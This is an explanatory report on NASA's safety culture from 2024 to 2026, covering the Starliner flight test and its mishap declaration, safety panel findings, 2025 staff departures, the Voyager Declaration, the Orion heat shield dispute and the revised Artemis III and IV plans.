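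Some interviewees traced the managers' attitude to the shuttle. Several of the leaders had worked in shuttle operations, where a crew in orbit usually had no other way home, so accepting some risk on the return was unavoidable. Wilmore and Williams, however, were aboard a space station with another company's capsule available.

The interviews record how people felt, and they took place after NASA had decided in the doubters' favour in August, which may have affected what people remembered. Commercial Crew Program staff also had grievances, since they felt overwhelmed by outsiders' demands. But the complaints came from several parts of NASA and from different ranks, and staff also gave the teams' dynamics and organisation low ratings in a survey. Roberto, who had studied the Columbia accident with two colleagues, recognised the same pattern of discouraged dissent and overly optimistic analysis.

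### A mishap that nobody declared

NASA did not formally classify the loss of control in June 2024 as either a mishap or a close call, although it had declared a close call after the uncrewed flight of 2019. In December 2025 the safety panel found that, as a result, it was unclear for an "excessive" time who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide. Declaring either one would have moved responsibility for the investigation from the teams arguing about the return to NASA's safety office. Susan Helms, by then the panel's chair, called that kind of independence one of the best practices in safety investigation.

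The panel asked NASA to write rules that unambiguously require a declaration whenever an event affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. The inspector general reached a similar view six months later. The auditors found that NASA took 21 months to classify the flight, and they blamed ambiguous rules for the delay, which had lasting effects. The rules may well be unclear, but they do not fully excuse NASA, because one criterion for a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious class, is an unexpected departure from controlled flight, and Starliner had lost control within sight of the station.

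Isaacman declared the flight a Type A mishap in February 2026 on the recommendation of the investigators, who wanted it in NASA's mishap database so that later programmes could learn from it. Journalists noted in headlines that the losses of Challenger and Columbia belong to the same class, but the class includes any mishap that costs $2 million or more. Isaacman pointed out that it also covered a recent wheels-up landing by a NASA research aircraft in Houston, which hurt nobody. Starliner qualified because of the loss of control and because its costs exceeded the threshold "by a factor of 100", or about $200 million. Michigan Public (2026) quotes the investigators' report as calling the mission "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety".

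### The case for NASA's handling of the return

NASA's leaders saw the August decision as proof that they had learned from the shuttle accidents. Bill Nelson, then the Administrator, told reporters that officials had made it knowing that past mistakes had led to the loss of two shuttles and their crews, GPB reported. An official quoted by Fortune (2024) said that people's emotional investment in each option made for "a healthy discourse". Investigators later heard accounts of the meetings that do not fit that description.

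The outcome is stronger evidence of reform. Managers dropped the request for pictures of Columbia's wing in 2003, and Griffin overruled two no-go votes in 2006. In 2024 the objectors secured weeks of further tests and analysis, and NASA did not put the crew through the return that the objectors feared. Despite his criticism, Precourt thought that NASA had "wisely and correctly" used the station as a refuge while engineers worked on the problem. NASA also investigated itself although no one had died. Klotz, in *NASA Leadership Lapse Compromised Safety In Starliner Crew Flight Test*, observes that criticism this severe has historically followed a fatal accident.

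Circumstances helped the objectors. NASA could keep the crew on the station and bring them home on a Crew Dragon, though this was expensive and embarrassing, whereas the doubters of 2006 were asking it to ground its only crewed vehicle for months. The report also says that the arguments became more productive only after Boeing had changed key people on its team and senior leaders had recognised that they should have stepped in sooner. The caution came after the most dangerous moment of the mission, the approach to the station. NASA had exposed Wilmore and Williams to that danger by accepting a thruster fault that it did not understand.

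### New managers and the next flights

Boeing did not contest the report. In a statement, it thanked NASA and said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical faults and "driven significant cultural changes" that matched the findings. Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" but gave no details at the February briefing.

In June 2026 Kent Rominger, another former astronaut on the safety panel, reported new leadership at NASA and Boeing, and a revised governance model that spelled out who was responsible for what during a mission. Boeing's mission managers now worked directly with NASA's. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, Rominger also said that the teams had closed 22 of the 28 in-flight anomalies. No Starliner mission has yet tested these reported arrangements.

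On 28 September 2026, NASA and Boeing set out their plan to fly the next mission, Starliner-1, with cargo and no crew. They aimed to launch in December or January, and by late October the date was January 2027. Astronauts will not fly until Starliner-2, which Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) puts in mid-2028, with Warren Hoburg in command.

Starliner-1 will test Boeing's measures to limit thruster heating, which include thermal barriers, metal paths that carry heat away, and software that fires the thrusters less often. In ground tests these lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F. Boeing will redesign the service module's valves before Starliner-2. Smith (2026), in *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028*, attributes the long gap between the flights to the outstanding engineering work, chiefly on the valves. This reverses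 the order of 2024, when NASA flew a crew first and looked for the cause of the thruster failures afterwards.

The pressures that the investigators described remain. NASA still wants two providers, and it plans to retire the station in 2030, which would leave Starliner about two years of service there. Isaacman argues that commercial stations will need crew transport long after that, and that NASA should not set "endless target launch dates". NASA also plans to take up options for a fifth and sixth Starliner mission, three months after the inspector general criticised it for authorising Boeing flights too early and questioned $127.9 million in payments. Boeing will not start work on those two missions until nearer the time. Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, reports that NASA accepted all six of the audit's recommendations, including clearer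 rules for classifying mishaps, access to companies' simulator tests, and no early payments to Boeing before Starliner is certified to carry crews.

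## Technical authority, staffing and Artemis, 2024 to 2026

A month before NASA chartered its own investigation of the Starliner flight, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) credited the decision to bring the capsule home empty to a strong safety culture. It found that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe rather than making dissenters prove it dangerous. The investigators later heard nearly the opposite on both points. Much of the difference is probably because the panel had observed formal reviews and spoken mostly with leaders, while the investigators also interviewed line engineers.

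The panel could not determine how NASA had come to waive the failure-tolerance requirement for the crew cabin's thrusters, apparently without the flight or test data to justify it. One of those thrusters failed during descent. The board had proposed a technical authority in 2003 largely to control such waivers.

### Who owns the risk

The panel linked this kind of confusion to the way NASA buys spacecraft. Under a service contract, the company makes most of the design decisions, but NASA is still responsible for the astronauts' safety. The panel wanted NASA to decide, before signing each contract, which risks belonged to the company, which belonged to the government and which they shared.

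NASA had not done this clearly for Starliner. Boeing led a mission management meeting that assessed the thruster data, then a NASA board asked for more analysis, and the panel found the relationship between the two ambiguous. Before the flight, the panel had asked NASA's leaders whether decisions about risk might drift to the contractor, and they had assured it that everyone understood who held which authority.

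Artemis depends on the same kind of contract for its lunar landers and spacesuits. NASA awarded many of the Artemis contracts before it had an overall design for the missions. It must now make sure the pieces work together, a job it assigned to contractors during the Apollo and shuttle programs. The panel thought the Moon to Mars Program Office, which NASA set up in 2023, had made this work more orderly.

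The panel was blunter in its next annual report, published in February 2026. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes its finding that NASA's responsibility for risk was "at times at odds with the 'services contract' mentality". The panel formally recommended contracts that give NASA enough technical insight and safety oversight to meet that responsibility.

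It also set out four principles for technical authority, which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists. The panel named changes of leadership, departing staff and uncertain budgets as threats to NASA's oversight, and events in 2025 put each principle under strain:

- Technical authority needs assured independence from cost and schedule. The panel worried that pressure to land on the Moon by a set date would override careful work on the lander, the spacesuits and refuelling in orbit.
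- Programmes should apply the same standards. The panel found that the form of the commercial crew contracts had influenced engineering staffing and the approach to verification, so the scrutiny a vehicle received could depend on how NASA had bought it.
- The work needs adequate resources. The panel wrote that people left NASA in 2025 "at a rate not seen in years".
- Leaders must stay committed. Janet Petro was running NASA in January 2025, Sean Duffy in July and Jared Isaacman by the end of December.

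The board had concentrated on independence in 2003, whereas the panel also asked for the resources to make use of it.

### The staff who left

NASA had more than 18,000 civil servants in January 2025. That year it projected that it would shrink to about 14,000, according to FLYING's *More Than 4,000 Personnel to Leave NASA*. About 3,870 people were leaving through two rounds of a voluntary resignation scheme, and another 500 through normal turnover. The safety panel later estimated that the workforce would be roughly 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960.

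The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *NASA: Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) that NASA lost 4,000 civil servants in 2025, or nearly 22 percent, and that 25 of its 36 major projects reported being affected. According to Allwork.Space's *NASA Workforce Cuts Put Major Space Projects at Risk* (2026), the programme for Orion, the capsule that carries Artemis crews, lost about 10 percent of its civil servants, and the programme for the rocket that launches Orion lost nearly 20 percent.

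These totals do not show how many of the people who left held technical authority, or which checks have stopped. Most projects in development reported no new delays or cost overruns over the year, but this is only mildly reassuring because a short-staffed project can stay on schedule by doing fewer checks.

### The Voyager Declaration

In July 2025, 287 current and former NASA employees signed a protest called the Voyager Declaration. Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration* presents it as a formal dissent under NASA's rules. The signers addressed it to Duffy, the interim Administrator, because their complaints concerned the whole agency and he was the last step in the chain of technical authority.

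In an open letter, NASA employees objected to cuts in staff and budgets, the shutdown of working spacecraft, withdrawal from international missions, the end of diversity programmes and proposed changes to technical authority. Eos' *NASA employees speak against cuts in open letter* reports that they saw the proposed changes to technical authority, together with a "culture of organizational silence", as a "dangerous turn away from the lessons learned following the Columbia disaster". They dedicated the letter to astronauts who had died in spaceflight accidents.

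NASA's press secretary replied that the job cuts were "designed to protect safety-critical roles" and that NASA would never compromise on safety, according to NNPA's *"Voyager Declaration" Warns NASA Missions at Risk from Budget Ax*. The reply did not address the complaint about silence.

The declaration fitted the dissent process poorly because NASA designed the process for disputes over a particular decision. The declaration was closer to a petition, a letter to the Administrator about many policies, several of them unrelated to safety.

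Scientific American counted 156 anonymous signers, more than half the total, and a process that depends on named dissenters cannot help people who are afraid to give their names. Six months earlier the safety panel had called open reprisal for raising a safety concern at NASA "exceedingly unlikely". The signers were criticising government policy, which was riskier. The head of the National Institutes of Health had said he would foster respectful dissent, but the Environmental Protection Agency had put more than 100 signers of a similar document on leave.

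A document from the Senate Commerce Committee also describes a "culture of fear" at NASA and cites a whistleblower who expected an astronaut to die within a few years. The document is openly hostile to the cuts, and the whistleblower's prediction is hard to test.

### The damaged heat shield

The dispute over Orion's heat shield is a better test of how NASA handles dissent, because it concerned one technical question and a flight would follow. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, the shield is 16.5 feet across and made of blocks of Avcoat, which chars and wears away to protect the capsule. When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned in December 2022, charred material had broken away from the shield in more than 100 places, and some of the gaps were over an inch deep.

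NASA had settled on a probable cause of the heat shield damage by October 2024. Orion dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then makes its final descent. According to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257*, NASA concluded that hot gas built up inside the shield's Avcoat material during this manoeuvre because the Avcoat was not porous enough to let it out, and the pressure cracked the shield. In December 2024 NASA announced that Artemis II would fly with its existing shield, on a changed re-entry path meant to limit heat build-up, and that the shields for later missions would be corrected.

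Replacing the heat shield would have delayed the flight further, as Scientific American reported, and the damage had already contributed to one postponement. NASA also believed it understood the fault and could avoid the conditions that had caused it. An independent review team examined the work, but NASA heavily redacted the team's report before releasing it. A member of the safety panel chaired that team in a separate capacity, but the panel itself had not reviewed the engineering when NASA announced its decision. By February 2026 the panel had "confidence in NASA's disciplined handling of known technical risks", according to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III*.

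Charles Camarda strongly disagreed. A specialist in heat protection, Camarda had flown as an astronaut on STS-114, the first shuttle mission after Columbia. Camarda's *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026) makes three main objections:

- NASA relied on a computer tool calibrated on samples four to six inches wide. It could flag conditions in which a crack might start, but could not predict whether the crack would grow or tear a chunk from a full-sized, curved shield. Camarda compared it to the model that engineers had stretched beyond its range to assess the foam strike on Columbia.
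- About 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces came off during the first burst of heating, before the phase that NASA blamed. Camarda concluded that a new path would do little to prevent the damage.
- NASA had missed earlier warnings. Avcoat had cracked and shed pieces in a ground test in 2019. Before that, engineers had filed a dissent against replacing the honeycomb shield used on Apollo, whose cell walls helped stop cracks from spreading, and programme leaders had dismissed it.

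By Camarda's own figures, more than half of those pieces came off later, which weakens the second objection. The third objection bears most directly on the post-Columbia reforms. If the account is right, engineers used the dissent process years before Artemis I and correctly identified a weakness in the new design, but did not change the decision.

### The January meeting

A few weeks after becoming Administrator, Isaacman reopened the discussion. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe* reports that he asked NASA's engineers and the chair of the review team to meet outside experts, including Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas. They met at headquarters on 8 January 2026 for more than three hours, with two reporters present. Ars Technica's *NASA chief reviews Orion heat shield* (2026) reported that Isaacman afterwards expressed "full confidence" in the shield.

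Camarda's account was much less flattering. He had one day to read the technical documents. Camarda said that Isaacman opened the meeting by saying the decision was final, and that he himself had no chance to present the case against it. The review team and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) did not present their findings either. NASA's engineers did show a test in which they had held a torch to the structure beneath the shield. They argued that this structure offered some protection if chunks of Avcoat came away, an argument Camarda considered desperate.

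In an interview that KEYT published, Olivas, who had served on the review team, called the mission's heat shield "deviant" and said NASA would not want to give its astronauts such a shield. KEYT nevertheless presented him as one of those who thought the mission was safe but acknowledged an unknown risk.

Inviting a public critic and reporters to the meeting was more open than anything NASA's managers did during Columbia's last flight. But if Isaacman had already decided, the meeting could serve to explain his decision without giving the dissent the kind of hearing that NASA's rules provide. A wrong decision would also have been more dangerous than in 2006, because a crew returning from the Moon cannot shelter in the space station.

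### What the flight showed

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, took four astronauts around the Moon and splashed down safely. Members of the safety panel later reviewed the heat shield inspection. According to a news report reproduced on the web page *Raumfahrt*, char had broken away from the shield in about nine places, compared with more than 100 on Artemis I. Paul Hill, a member of the panel, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying".

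The safe landing alone is weak evidence that NASA made the right decision. If the heat shield had had a one in 20 chance of failing, NASA would have been wrong to accept that risk, yet the crew would still have come home 19 times out of 20. Shuttle managers had made the mistake of treating safe landings as evidence that foam strikes were an acceptable risk.

The inspection is much better evidence. The large fall in damage supports NASA's explanation and counts against Camarda's prediction that the new path would make little difference. It does not refute his broader complaint that the computer tool could not put a reliable limit on the worst case, and one flight cannot show how much damage might vary from shield to shield. The flight reflected better on NASA's engineering than on its handling of the dissent. Outsiders cannot fully judge whether the decision was sound, because that depends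 on what NASA knew before launch, and the redactions hide some of it.

### Isaacman's changes

Isaacman welcomed the panel's February 2026 report in a statement that NASA released with it, saying that the agency was already making changes and that the report added urgency. He promised to turn contractor posts into civil service jobs and to choose more deliberately between building a system, buying it and paying for a service. In its report for 2021, the panel had asked for criteria for such choices.

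The staffing change could strengthen technical authority, because NASA needs its own experts to check companies' claims. NASA resumed hiring and began recruiting technical staff for two-year terms that could become permanent, according to NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA's Plan to Land on the Moon*. But the president's budget request for 2027 would cut NASA's funding by more than 20 percent, and GAO was unsure NASA could hire the people it needed. Congress had kept funding roughly level in 2026 despite an earlier request for deep cuts.

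Some critics thought the panel was asking for too much government control. Zimmerman argued in *NASA's corrupt Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* that the panel blamed the whole private sector for Boeing's failures and barely mentioned that SpaceX had succeeded under the same kind of contract. He thought more NASA control would stifle the companies making the fastest progress. He also accused the panel of ignoring the dangers of Orion, NASA's own capsule.

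The comparison with SpaceX is a fair argument against abandoning fixed-price contracts. It is less persuasive against the panel's request for insight, because NASA needs to know enough about a vehicle to tell a good contractor from a struggling one. The panel itself wrote that it was hard to imagine a contractor other than SpaceX meeting a challenge of such scale and pace.

Isaacman's largest change concerned Artemis III, which was meant to be the first crewed lunar landing since 1972. The panel reported that the mission "cannot be accomplished with appropriate margins of safety" as planned. It combined too many firsts, including a new lander, refuelling in orbit, new spacesuits and a landing near the Moon's south pole. SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship rocket, is 171 feet tall, and the panel doubted that such a tall, narrow vehicle could land safely on uneven, poorly lit ground.

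Two days after the report came out, NASA announced that Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit. The crew will practise meeting and docking with test versions of one or both landers, SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon. CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?* gives mid-2027 as the target date. Isaacman indicated that the timing was a coincidence and that NASA had been discussing the changes for some time. The panel had been warning about the mission since its report for 2023, so it may have influenced those discussions.

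### The dispute over Artemis IV

The new plan moved the landing, and many of its risks, to Artemis IV in 2028. On 22 October 2026 the panel praised Isaacman for many positive changes and was especially pleased with the new Artemis III. It then said it would formally recommend re-examining Artemis IV, in much the same words it had used about Artemis III eight months earlier. Smith's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) describes its reasons.

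The lander must refuel in space before it can land on the Moon. Tanker flights must first fill an orbiting depot with very cold propellant, some of which boils away in storage. SpaceX plans to demonstrate the transfer for the first time in early 2027. Charlie Precourt, the panel member who had criticised NASA's approach to Starliner's return, said the panel had heard that one landing would take 22 launches. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called that incorrect and gave a figure of six to eight.

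The difference matters because each extra launch could be delayed, and more propellant boils away during a delay. Musk knows the vehicle better than the panel does but also has a commercial interest in the lower number. No one can confirm either figure until SpaceX has moved propellant between spacecraft and measured the losses.

The panel's concern about the landing test does not depend on that number. NASA requires one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, a test SpaceX plans for late 2027. NASA does not require the lander to lift off and return to lunar orbit, so the first lander to attempt that could have astronauts aboard. They would also have fewer ways to abort than Apollo crews had. Precourt asked for a detailed plan of ground and flight tests for every objective, including those of the companies' uncrewed missions.

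NASA's schedule leaves little time for more tests. Isaacman wants astronauts on the Moon before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China lands its own crew, and he hopes for a second landing in 2028. The day after the panel spoke, NASA published Beckinger's *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (2026), which kept 2028 as the target.
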